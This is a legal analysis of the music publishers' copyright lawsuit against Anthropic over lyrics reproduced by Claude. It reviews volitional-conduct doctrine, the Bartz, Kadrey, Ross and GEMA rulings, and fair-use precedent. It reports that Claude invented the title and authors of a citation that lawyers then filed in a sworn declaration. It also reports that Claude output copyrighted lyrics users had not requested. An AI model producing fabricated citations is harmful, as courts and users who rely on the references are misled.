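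According to Music Business Worldwide's account of their motion, the publishers found in Anthropic's records that Claude had reproduced lyrics for users who asked for translations or chords, wanted help with homework, or were writing articles designed to rank well in search engines. The publishers say it often did so when users had not asked for the lyrics, or had asked for "new" content. These examples seriously weaken Anthropic's early argument that nobody would use Claude in this way, but they don't show how common such output was or how many of the 499 songs it involved.

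A user's request for a lyric doesn't by itself show that Claude copied it, since Claude may have refused or given the wrong words. Anthropic made this point in 2025 about a query on Bob Dylan that the publishers had cited in their complaint, objecting that they "do not allege that Claude returned an output that was infringing" (Complete Music Update, 2025). Anthropic also said in its cross-motion that the publishers' own agents had written the prompts for many of the outputs the publishers complain about.

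### The faulty citation

Anthropic's lawyers also made an embarrassing mistake while arguing over the sample. Anthropic had supported its proposal with a sworn declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, who wrote that peer-reviewed research "extensively supported" a 25% margin of error. She cited an article in *The American Statistician*, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", supposedly by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. At the May hearing, the publishers' lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, told van Keulen that no such article existed. Dutant and Staffel are real philosophers, but Dutant confirmed in writing that they had never worked together.

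Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins had introduced the error. One of them explained in a declaration (Latham & Watkins, 2025) that the team had found a real article to support Chen's testimony, then given Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers missed this when they checked the citations by hand, along with wording errors that Claude had introduced in other citations.

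The publishers disputed that this was only a formatting problem. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they pointed out that the real article mentions margins from 10% to 50%, so it hardly establishes 25% as a standard. They wanted van Keulen to throw out the whole declaration. She struck the paragraph containing the false citation and said the error undermined the declaration's overall credibility.

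The mistake probably made little difference to the size of the sample. At the same hearing, before Anthropic had explained the citation, van Keulen said a 25% margin was likely "too large" and indicated she would reject both proposals. Anthropic had to produce five times as many records as it had offered. The error also has no bearing on whether Claude reproduced lyrics, since it concerned how many records to examine.

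### Who makes the copy

Anthropic's main defence on output is that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer. Anthropic (2024) made this argument during the preliminary injunction dispute, saying that the publishers themselves had engaged in the "volitional conduct" behind the outputs they challenged. If this is right, the investigators' tests help the publishers much less. A copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright, so nobody would infringe when the prompter is working for the owner.

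The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the material, copied it onto its servers, trained Claude on it and built the system that delivers it, while users supply only a prompt, some without knowing they will receive somebody else's lyrics. Since the publishers have withdrawn their secondary claims, they can hold Anthropic liable for output only if they win this argument.

Both sides must address three Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), Giganews ran servers for Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups. Users had uploaded a pornography publisher's images, which the servers stored and sent to other users on request. The court held that a direct infringer has to be the direct cause of the copying. Giganews was not, because its system only responded automatically to users' actions.

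The court applied the same idea in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about photographs of homes on a property website. It said a plaintiff could show volitional conduct with evidence that the defendant exercised control beyond the general operation of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. Zillow was not directly liable for the photographs on its main listings pages, because outside parties had supplied them and Zillow's software had processed them automatically. But it was directly liable for several thousand photographs in a home-design section of the site, because its staff had selected and tagged them to make them searchable.

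In *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021), a website owner had left a photographer's picture of the Indianapolis skyline on its server. The court held that this was a public display, even though a visitor needed the picture's exact web address to find it. The publishers can use *Bell* to argue that material can be on public display even if few people ever look at it. The case is less useful for deciding who causes Claude's output, because the picture was already on the server as a finished copy, while Claude generates its text only after someone types a prompt.

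*Giganews* fits Claude less well than Anthropic needs it to, because the users in that case supplied the images. A user who asks Claude for the words of "Halo" supplies only a title, and the words come from a model that Anthropic trained on text it had collected. The difference is a bit like that between a shop where customers photocopy their own books and a shop that keeps the books behind the counter and copies pages on request. The publishers therefore rely on *VHT*, saying that Anthropic "selected" the lyrics when it assembled its training datasets.

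But Zillow's staff picked individual photographs, whereas Anthropic says it gathered almost everything on the public web and never looked for lyrics. Choosing the whole web may not count as selecting a particular song. The fine-tuning evidence could be valuable because the reviewers allegedly judged answers that contained specific lyrics, but how valuable depends on how many of the 499 songs appear in the fine-tuning dataset.

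A fourth Ninth Circuit decision may help Anthropic most. In *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014), Dish, a television company, offered customers a recorder that could save the main networks' evening programmes. Dish chose which networks this feature covered and how long the recordings stayed available, but customers had to switch it on. The court held that the customer, not Dish, made the copies. So a company can supply the system and choose much of the content without being the one who copies it. The comparison is imperfect because Dish had a licence to transmit the programmes to its customers, while Anthropic had no licence for the lyrics.

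The publishers also quote *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), in which a federal trial judge in California held that automated steps were volitional because the defendant had designed its software to carry them out for its financial benefit. A broad reading of that holding would leave little of the volitional conduct requirement, since Giganews and Dish also designed their systems and made money from them. Lee isn't bound by a trial court's decision, and she could not follow this one where it conflicts with Ninth Circuit precedent.

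Anthropic's theory is most convincing when a user asks for the lyrics of a named song, because the user chooses what to copy and causes Claude to produce it. It is much less convincing for the Buddy Holly prompt. That user asked for a new song and got "American Pie", but would be a direct infringer under Anthropic's theory. Not knowing the lyrics were copied would be no defence, because direct infringement does not require knowledge. The publishers object that this would punish people for infringements they "never requested and could not control".

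Lee could therefore find that users make the copies they directly request, while Anthropic is responsible for lyrics that nobody asked for. That would leave the publishers with a claim over far fewer songs, because their evidence for all 499 comes from direct requests. They report only dozens of successful tests with other kinds of prompt, although Anthropic's user records may contain more examples.

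### Guardrails and Amodei's statements

The publishers say that Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors. Anthropic says it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic had a general safeguard before the October 2023 lawsuit and added measures aimed at lyrics afterwards. The timing matters more for judging how seriously Anthropic took the problem before the lawsuit than for deciding who made a copy.

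In early 2024 Anthropic described its safeguards as a lasting solution and said that "no one should be able to replicate" what the publishers had done. The publishers say Claude continued to reproduce lyrics after they sued, including those of "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". In January 2025 Lee approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails and set up a procedure for it to investigate failures the publishers reported. The agreement did not end the lawsuit, although Gizmodo described it as a settlement. In its reply brief, Anthropic cites an expert analysis that calls the current guardrails "extremely effective", but even effective guardrails cannot undo copies that Claude produced earlier.

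In 2025 the publishers used the guardrails to support their contributory infringement claim, which they have since dropped. In their August 2026 brief, which PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises, they argue instead that the guardrails show control, and therefore volition. This argument has some force, because a company that can check an answer before the user sees it has more influence over that answer than a photocopier's maker has over a customer's copies. But being able to stop someone from copying is different from causing the copy, and courts usually consider the power to stop infringement when deciding vicarious liability. Accepting a strong form of the argument would also have an unfortunate effect, because Lee would be making a developer that installed filters more exposed to liability than one that did nothing.

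Anthropic's own argument about control is weak. Its terms of service forbid users from requesting copyrighted material, and it has suggested that the publishers broke those terms when they tested Claude. A contract can settle how Anthropic and its customers divide responsibility between themselves, but it cannot change which of them caused a copy. The terms would also do little to shift the blame to a user who never asked for a lyric.

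The publishers also quote two statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to argue that the company has no fair use defence for lyrics in Claude's output. In an April 2024 interview he said, "I think everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content." He later testified in a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, that models should not do this because it is "against the law to do so".

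A court can treat a chief executive's words as evidence against the company, and Amodei's will make it awkward for Anthropic to defend verbatim output as harmless. But his opinion about the law doesn't bind Lee. His statements are also compatible with Anthropic's position on volition. Someone can believe that reproducing a lyric without permission is illegal, and that a company should try to prevent it, but still think the user who asked for the lyric is the one who broke the law.

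## Reading the earlier rulings on AI and copyright

Anthropic's defence of the training rests almost entirely on fair use. Lee has to follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, but neither appears to have decided whether training an AI model is fair use. The main rulings so far come from two judges in her district, an appeals court in Philadelphia and a court in Munich. She can adopt or reject their reasoning.

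### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. To build a digital library, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It trained its models on books selected from this library, but it also kept books it had no plans to train on.

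In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled on each use in this conduct separately. He held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one without adding copies. He held that training was fair use too. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, because Anthropic could have bought them and each download replaced a sale.

When he considered the purpose of the use, Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". He compared Claude to a person who reads books to learn how to write and then writes something different. The authors argued that Claude would harm their market by producing a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to competing books, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He also refused to count as harm the fees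 authors might have earned by licensing their books for training, because he thought the law did not entitle them to that market.

The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, but Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had received infringing text.

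The music publishers' lawsuit is much closer to that different case. *Bartz* still gives Lee a reason to find training fair even if Claude memorised the lyrics. It is much less useful on output, and its reasoning about training is also harder to apply here, because Alsup relied on the lack of infringing output when he considered how much Anthropic had taken and whether the training replaced sales of the books.

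Alsup left the claims over the pirated library for trial and let the authors represent a class of copyright owners. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, so the potential award was very large. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. The owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past conduct but kept any claims over infringing output.

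Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won final approval in July 2026. That date may be wrong, because the same article wrongly implies that an appeals court later affirmed *Bartz*. The parties settled before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's ruling on fair use.

The settlement doesn't set a price for other copyright owners either. At the settlement's rate, the 499 songs in *Concord I* would bring in about $1.5 million. But Anthropic settled to avoid a trial over piracy, and Lee has kept the piracy claims out of *Concord I*.

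### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same district. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed licences with publishers but downloaded the books from pirate libraries instead. Both sides asked for summary judgment on fair use, as the parties have in *Concord I*, and Chhabria ruled for Meta.

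Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, so the outcome depended mainly on market harm. The authors made two arguments about it, and he rejected both. They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed that it would not output more than about 50 words of any of them, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text. They also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. He considered this circular, because they could lose those fees only if they had a right to charge them, and they had no such right if training was fair use.

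The finding about 50 words would not carry over easily to songs. Fifty words are less than a tenth of one percent of a 90,000-word novel, but they are a sixth of a 300-word lyric and might include the whole chorus. The publishers' prompt tests are also far stronger evidence of regurgitation than anything the authors had.

Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a better argument, now usually called market dilution. A language model can produce a huge number of books quickly and cheaply. Even if none of them copies a protected sentence, together they may take sales from the authors whose books helped train the model. He expected this argument would often win the fourth factor for copyright owners, and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

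But the authors had barely raised the argument and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. Meta's expert had looked for an effect on sales of their books and found none. A plaintiff claiming dilution would need to show, for example, that people were buying AI-written books of the same kind and that sales of human-written ones were falling as a result. Chhabria said that without such evidence he had to rule for Meta, but he stressed that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Because the thirteen authors had not brought a class action, the ruling settled only their own claims.

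His discussion of dilution was not needed for the result, since Meta won anyway. Such remarks are dicta, and even a lower court in the same district would not have to follow them. The rest of the decision doesn't bind Lee either.

Chhabria also ruled for Meta on a claim about copyright management information. The authors said Meta had removed copyright notices to conceal its infringement, but he had found that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal. If Lee finds that Anthropic's training was fair use and follows this reasoning, the publishers could lose their second surviving claim as well.

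### Where Alsup and Chhabria disagree

Both judges ruled for the AI company on training, and they agreed about more than the tone of Chhabria's opinion suggests.

| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Was the training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for AI training licences count as market harm? | No | No |
| Does competition from AI-written books that copy nothing count? | No | Yes, if the authors prove it |
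| Is downloading pirated books a separate use from training on them? | Yes | No, if the company downloads them for training |

Their main disagreement is about dilution. Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy", because a person taught to write can produce only so many books, while one person with a language model can produce any number. The disagreement is primarily about the law. Chhabria read the fourth factor, "the effect of the use upon the potential market", to include any harm that the copying makes possible. Alsup counted only the kinds of harm that copyright law is meant to prevent, which exclude lawful competition from new works.

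Both readings have some merit. The wording of the fourth factor doesn't limit how the harm must come about, which favours Chhabria. But an author has no right to stop someone from reading their spy novel and writing a better one, and it would be odd if the same lawful competition became a reason to find infringement just because a machine did the writing. Chhabria's best answer is that the human writer doesn't need to make an unlicensed copy of the novel, whereas the developer does. The judge must decide whether to excuse that copy, so it seems reasonable to consider its consequences.

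The choice would affect whether Lee can avoid a trial. If she agrees with Alsup, she can set dilution aside without looking at sales figures. If she agrees with Chhabria, she has to decide whether the publishers have enough evidence of it, and conflicting expert testimony could leave that question to a jury.

Chhabria also thought dilution would affect some works more than others. AI-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. This is awkward for the publishers, because many of the songs in *Concord I* are famous. Someone who wants the words of a Rolling Stones song is unlikely to accept new lyrics instead. Dilution might hurt unknown songwriters more, or the sale of songs for advertisements and background music, where the customer may not care who wrote the words.

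The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use from training. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, so the training's transformative purpose counted in Meta's favour. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by uploading pieces of them to other people. The disagreement matters more for *Concord II* and the BMG suit, which include allegations of torrenting, than for *Concord I*.

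### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison with human learning six weeks before Alsup used it. In its May 2025 report, the Office noted that people remember only imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer copies whole works exactly and a model can analyse them almost instantly. It still thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, to a degree that depended on what the model did once released. It saw a weaker case for fair use where a company trained a model to produce work that competes with the originals.

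The Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm but acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". Unlike both California judges, it also thought that lost fees for training licences should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It counted effective guardrails in developers' favour, since they reduce the amount of protected text that reaches the public.

The Copyright Office expected that some training would be fair use and some would not, but it did not offer a rule that would decide *Concord I*. It saw research that keeps protected text out of a model's output as most likely to be fair use. It saw a company that copies huge numbers of creative works to make competing ones for profit as least likely, especially if the company accessed them illegally. Claude is somewhere between the two, because it is commercial and can write lyrics, but most people use it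 for other things.

The report isn't binding, because the Office registers copyrights and advises Congress but has no power to decide what counts as fair use. A court may give the report's views whatever weight their reasoning deserves. The Office released the report as a "pre-publication version", and President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the following day. A defendant can use both facts to argue that the report deserves less deference, though neither makes its analysis wrong. Chhabria's ruling on dilution is probably more useful to the publishers, since it comes from a judge applying the law to a real dispute, but the report shows that he wasn't alone in his view.

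### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The only appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training found that the use was not fair. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that has since closed. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the original ruling a "landmark". There seem to have been no other US rulings on fair use in AI training in 2026.

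Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a decision. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from about ten million decisions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, her opinion for the three-judge panel, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains how Ross trained the search engine.

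A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from decisions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. For the "great" answer, they most often used the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then converted the memos into a form a computer could learn from.

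The case was about 2,243 headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard it in the trial court, had compared a larger batch, one by one, with the memos and the decisions. He kept those where the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the decision, that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. Bibas had left fair use to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind, writing at the start of the new ruling that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*).

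The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because the editors had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to word it. It also held that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

The court accepted that training on the headnotes was a slightly different use from publishing them, but called it only an intermediate step. It judged the use by the final product, a research service meant to replace Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". The evidence of competition was unusually direct, since Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms switched.

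On market harm, the court found damage to both the value of the headnotes and the potential markets for them, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a collection of case summaries. One of those markets was licensing headnotes to train AI, which Mills quotes the court as finding was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters did not have to show that it had already sold such licences, and the court noted that the company had used the headnotes to train its own AI products.

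Justia also lists the commercial nature of the use and the substantial amount copied among the court's reasons. Bibas had decided the second factor and the third, the amount copied, in Ross's favor, as Ballard Spahr (2025) explains, but thought that purpose and market harm outweighed them.

Ross had the burden of proof, and having too little evidence badly hurt its case. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that Ross hadn't shown that its product was not a substitute for Westlaw, or that there was no potential market for training data. Ross also hadn't shown that it needed to copy the headnotes. In earlier cases, courts had excused software companies that copied a program to learn how to make their own products work with it, but Ross could have paid people to write questions without using Westlaw.

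Mills describes the decision too broadly, as making AI training unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court relied on several factors together, and the close similarity between the two products was central to its reasoning. It also stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it returned passages from existing decisions and wrote nothing new. Before the appeal hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had pointed to two other differences from the big generative AI cases, namely that headnotes are not very creative and that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material it copied.

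These differences do not all help Anthropic. Song lyrics are much more creative than headnotes, so the second factor should favour the publishers more than it favoured Thomson Reuters. But Claude's purpose is very different from that of Ross's search engine. Claude can write software or explain chemistry, which no lyrics website does. The comparison with Ross is closer when a user asks Claude for a lyric and receives it, because Claude then serves the same purpose as a lyrics website.

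*Ross* also seems to conflict with *Bartz* and *Kadrey* over fees for training licences, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Courts have generally held that owners can't count lost fees for a transformative use, because the law never gave them control of that market. Both California judges thought the training was highly transformative, so the fees didn't count, whereas the Third Circuit thought Ross's training was barely transformative, so the rule didn't help Ross. If this explains the difference, Lee's view of Anthropic's purpose will largely determine whether the publishers can claim lost training fees.

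Commentators disagreed about the decision, as expected. Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued that its fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. That criticism matters little for lyrics, since there are countless ways to write a song about heartbreak. Lawyers expect courts to test how far the decision reaches almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

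The Third Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California. Ross would normally have until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review this one, and longer if it first asked the Third Circuit to rehear the case.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

None of the three American cases was about songs. A court in Munich has ruled on lyrics, and on whether memorising a work inside a model is itself infringement, a question Alsup could leave aside.

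GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics, and GEMA used simple prompts to get ChatGPT to reproduce them largely as written. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It held OpenAI liable for damages and ordered the company to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in output.

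The court found that the models' weights contained the lyrics. It compared the training text with the output and concluded that the lyrics were too long and distinctive to match by accident. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns learned from the whole training set, not individual texts. The court replied that how a work is stored makes no difference if people can get it out again. Under European law a reproduction can take any form, so a lyric spread across billions of numbers is still a reproduction.

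OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court thought the exception could cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training set, but it did not cover a lasting copy inside the model, because keeping the whole lyric goes beyond analysing it and harms the owner's ability to sell it.

OpenAI's final argument, much like Anthropic's, was that the user who types the prompt is responsible for the output. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the models, and the prompts were too simple to determine the words of the answer. GEMA lost on one claim, that garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

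The facts of the Munich case are closer to *Concord I* than those of any American ruling, but Germany has no general fair use defence, only a list of specific exceptions. A developer that falls outside all of them loses, however useful or transformative its product is, so the Munich judges never had to balance the purpose of training against the harm to the market. Their ruling on responsibility does not transfer directly either, because they were not applying the Ninth Circuit's requirement of volitional conduct.

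Lee might still find their reasoning about memorisation helpful. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine". A model that reliably produces a complete lyric seems to fit that definition. But this would only help the publishers establish infringement. Alsup was prepared to assume that Claude contained compressed copies of the authors' books, and he still found that the training was fair use.

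Not all European judges agree with the Munich court. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image-generating model was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because it did not store the photographs used to train it. The two decisions involved different statutes and evidence. GEMA could show that the model produced nearly complete lyrics, and the publishers have the same kind of evidence against Anthropic.

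### The OpenAI litigation in New York

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is considering many of the same questions as Lee, in a much larger case. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent Stein a dozen similar suits to handle together. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

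Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial, and he had apparently not ruled by early December. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The authors and news publishers answer that the companies copied their works without a licence and used them to make competing products.

Stein will probably have more evidence about output than Alsup or Chhabria had. In January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, four times as many records as Anthropic had to produce in *Concord I*. He had earlier let authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringe copyright, even though a summary need not repeat the original's sentences, but he decided only that their allegations were plausible.

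On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which outsiders file to inform or persuade the court. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main American trade groups for record labels and music publishers support the authors and news publishers. Library associations, digital rights groups and technology companies support OpenAI and Microsoft. *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs* (Harfield, 2026) counts 52 briefs and finds that most support the copyright owners. Harfield was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of those briefs. The count is weak evidence of who should win, since a judge is supposed to weigh the arguments and not the number of people making them.

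Some briefs address points on which earlier judges disagreed. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, formally supports neither party but sides with OpenAI on most of the law. He thinks market dilution is a collective and speculative harm that fits poorly with individual copyrights. On piracy, he takes a position between Alsup's and Chhabria's, arguing that a company's reliance on dubious sources is not a separate use but may bear on market harm. He would also judge how transformative a model is by its output "under realistic conditions". If Lee took that approach, Anthropic's records of real conversations would count for more than the publishers' prompt tests.

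Sag also says it is impossible to license content at the scale of the internet. The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency argue in a brief that licences for AI training are workable. Both claims may be true, but for different material. Nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page, but a few large publishers control the rights to a great many songs.

The US government has also taken OpenAI's side. Rijo reports that OpenAI quoted 20 briefs in support of fair use, including the government's. The administration therefore disagrees with much of the Copyright Office's report, although Stein doesn't have to defer to either. Ross had already cited a Justice Department statement on AI in *Ross*. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.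 The Third Circuit later ruled against Ross.

Neither Stein nor Lee has to follow the other's decision, but whoever rules second will have a detailed opinion on generative AI to agree or disagree with. An appeal in the New York case would go to the Second Circuit and an appeal in *Concord I* to the Ninth, so the two courts could reach different answers and leave the Supreme Court to choose between them.

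## Judging the purpose of the copying

Under the first fair use factor, Lee has to decide how to describe Anthropic's purpose in using the lyrics. Anthropic says it trained a general-purpose model on the text of the public web. The publishers say it copied song lyrics to build a product that supplies song lyrics. Neither description is false, but the first makes a finding of fair use likely and the second makes it very unlikely.

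### Defining the use

Anthropic treats training and output as separate uses, while the publishers treat them as one. Their descriptions also differ in scope, since Anthropic talks about text in general and the publishers talk about their own lyrics. Lee could side with Anthropic on one point and the publishers on the other, so she has four possible definitions.

| Training and output are | Anthropic copied | The purpose was | Likely effect on the first factor |
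|---|---|---|---|
| separate uses | text in general | to teach a model the patterns of language | strongly favours Anthropic on training |
| separate uses | these lyrics | whatever the lyrics contributed to Claude | depends on evidence that is thin on both sides |
| one use | text in general | to build an assistant that does many things, including sometimes reproducing lyrics | probably favours Anthropic, but less strongly |
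| one use | these lyrics | to supply lyrics and write competing ones | favours the publishers |

Both sides rely on *Warhol*'s instruction to examine the specific use that the plaintiff challenges. Anthropic argues that merging training with output goes against that instruction, according to PayAuthors' summary of its September reply, but it also wants Lee to consider its use of other text. Concord Music Group and the other publishers argue that the instruction limits Lee to the use of their lyrics, but they want her to consider training and output together.

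Anthropic has the better argument on whether training and output are separate acts. They happen at different times, and different people may be responsible for them. In *Bartz*, Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) also dealt separately with each thing Anthropic had done with the books. But nobody trains a model just to train it, so Lee can hardly judge the purpose of the training without looking at what Claude does. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit judged the copying by its purpose and excused a company that had copied Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Third Circuit also looked at what the copying was for in *Ross*, but reached the opposite result. Lee could therefore rule on training and output separately but still count the output as evidence of the training's purpose.

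*Warhol* helps her less with the material, because it concerned a single photograph. If she asks whether Anthropic had a good reason to copy each work, almost everything in the training data would fail, since Claude would have learned English just as well without any particular web page. If she asks only about the training data as a whole, a developer could include works it specifically wanted to reproduce and defend the copying by saying that everything else was useful. She could avoid both problems by asking about lyrics as a category, but then someone would have to show what lyrics contributed to Claude.

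### *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a 1994 case about a song parody. The rap group 2 Live Crew had released "Pretty Woman", a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", after the publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused permission. The parody copied the original's first line and opening bass riff, then departed from it. An appeals court ruled against the group, largely because it had copied for profit, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

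The Court asked whether the new work replaces the original or is transformative, and said that the more transformative a work is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

The Court also explained that a parodist has a good claim to borrow because nobody would get the joke unless the parody resembled the song it mocks. Someone who borrows a famous song to mock something else has a weaker claim, and someone who borrows it only "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh" has hardly any. But the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether 2 Live Crew had taken too much of the music and whether the parody harmed the market for other rap versions.

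### *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

After *Campbell*, courts often called a use transformative because it gave the original a new meaning. The Supreme Court narrowed that approach in 2023, in a case about a portrait of Prince that the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took in 1981. In 1984 she licensed it to *Vanity Fair* for $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on it. Warhol made 15 more pictures from the photograph, but Goldsmith did not learn about them until 2016. After Prince died that year, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of them, an orange portrait, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received nothing.

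The Court held by seven votes to two that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Its reasoning had four steps.

1. **Identify the use.** The Court considered only the Foundation's licence to Condé Nast. It expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures.
2. **Compare the purposes.** Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince that a magazine could print with a story about him. Their purposes were substantially the same even though they looked different. If a new look or message were enough, a film studio could adapt a novel without permission, because every adaptation adds something.
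3. **Weigh the difference against commercial gain.** A difference in purpose is a matter of degree, and a judge has to balance it against the commercial nature of the use.
4. **Look for another justification.** If the purposes are the same or very similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the user unless there was some other good reason to copy. The Foundation had none, since the picture did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph.

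The third step is to weigh how different the purpose is against how commercial the use is. A use with a very different purpose can be fair even if it makes a lot of money, but a commercial use with only a slightly different purpose probably isn't fair.

### How much Anthropic's profits matter

The publishers emphasize Anthropic's wealth. In their March motion, they described the company as worth $380 billion, with annual revenue approaching $14 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion asking judge to rule* (2026). They argue that songwriters lose more of their incentive to write when such a company doesn't pay than when someone with no assets copies a song for no profit.

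Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence of why it copied a particular song, though. In *Campbell*, the Court pointed out that most of the activities listed in the fair use statute, such as news reporting and research, are usually done for profit. The publishers' argument is stronger for output, because when Claude gives a paying customer a lyric, Anthropic earns money from a service that other companies need a licence to provide. The connection between training and profit is less direct, because Anthropic sells access to Claude and not to its training data. The company in *Sega* also copied to sell products, and the Ninth Circuit gave that little weight because the profit came only indirectly from the copying.

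The publishers also say that Alsup ignored the commercial nature of Anthropic's training in *Bartz*, and that Chhabria acknowledged the commercial nature of Meta's training in *Kadrey* but gave it no weight. They may be right that *Warhol* requires courts to weigh it. But weighing it probably would not have changed either result, because both judges found the training highly transformative, and under *Campbell* that makes commercial gain less important.

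### What the publishers say the records show

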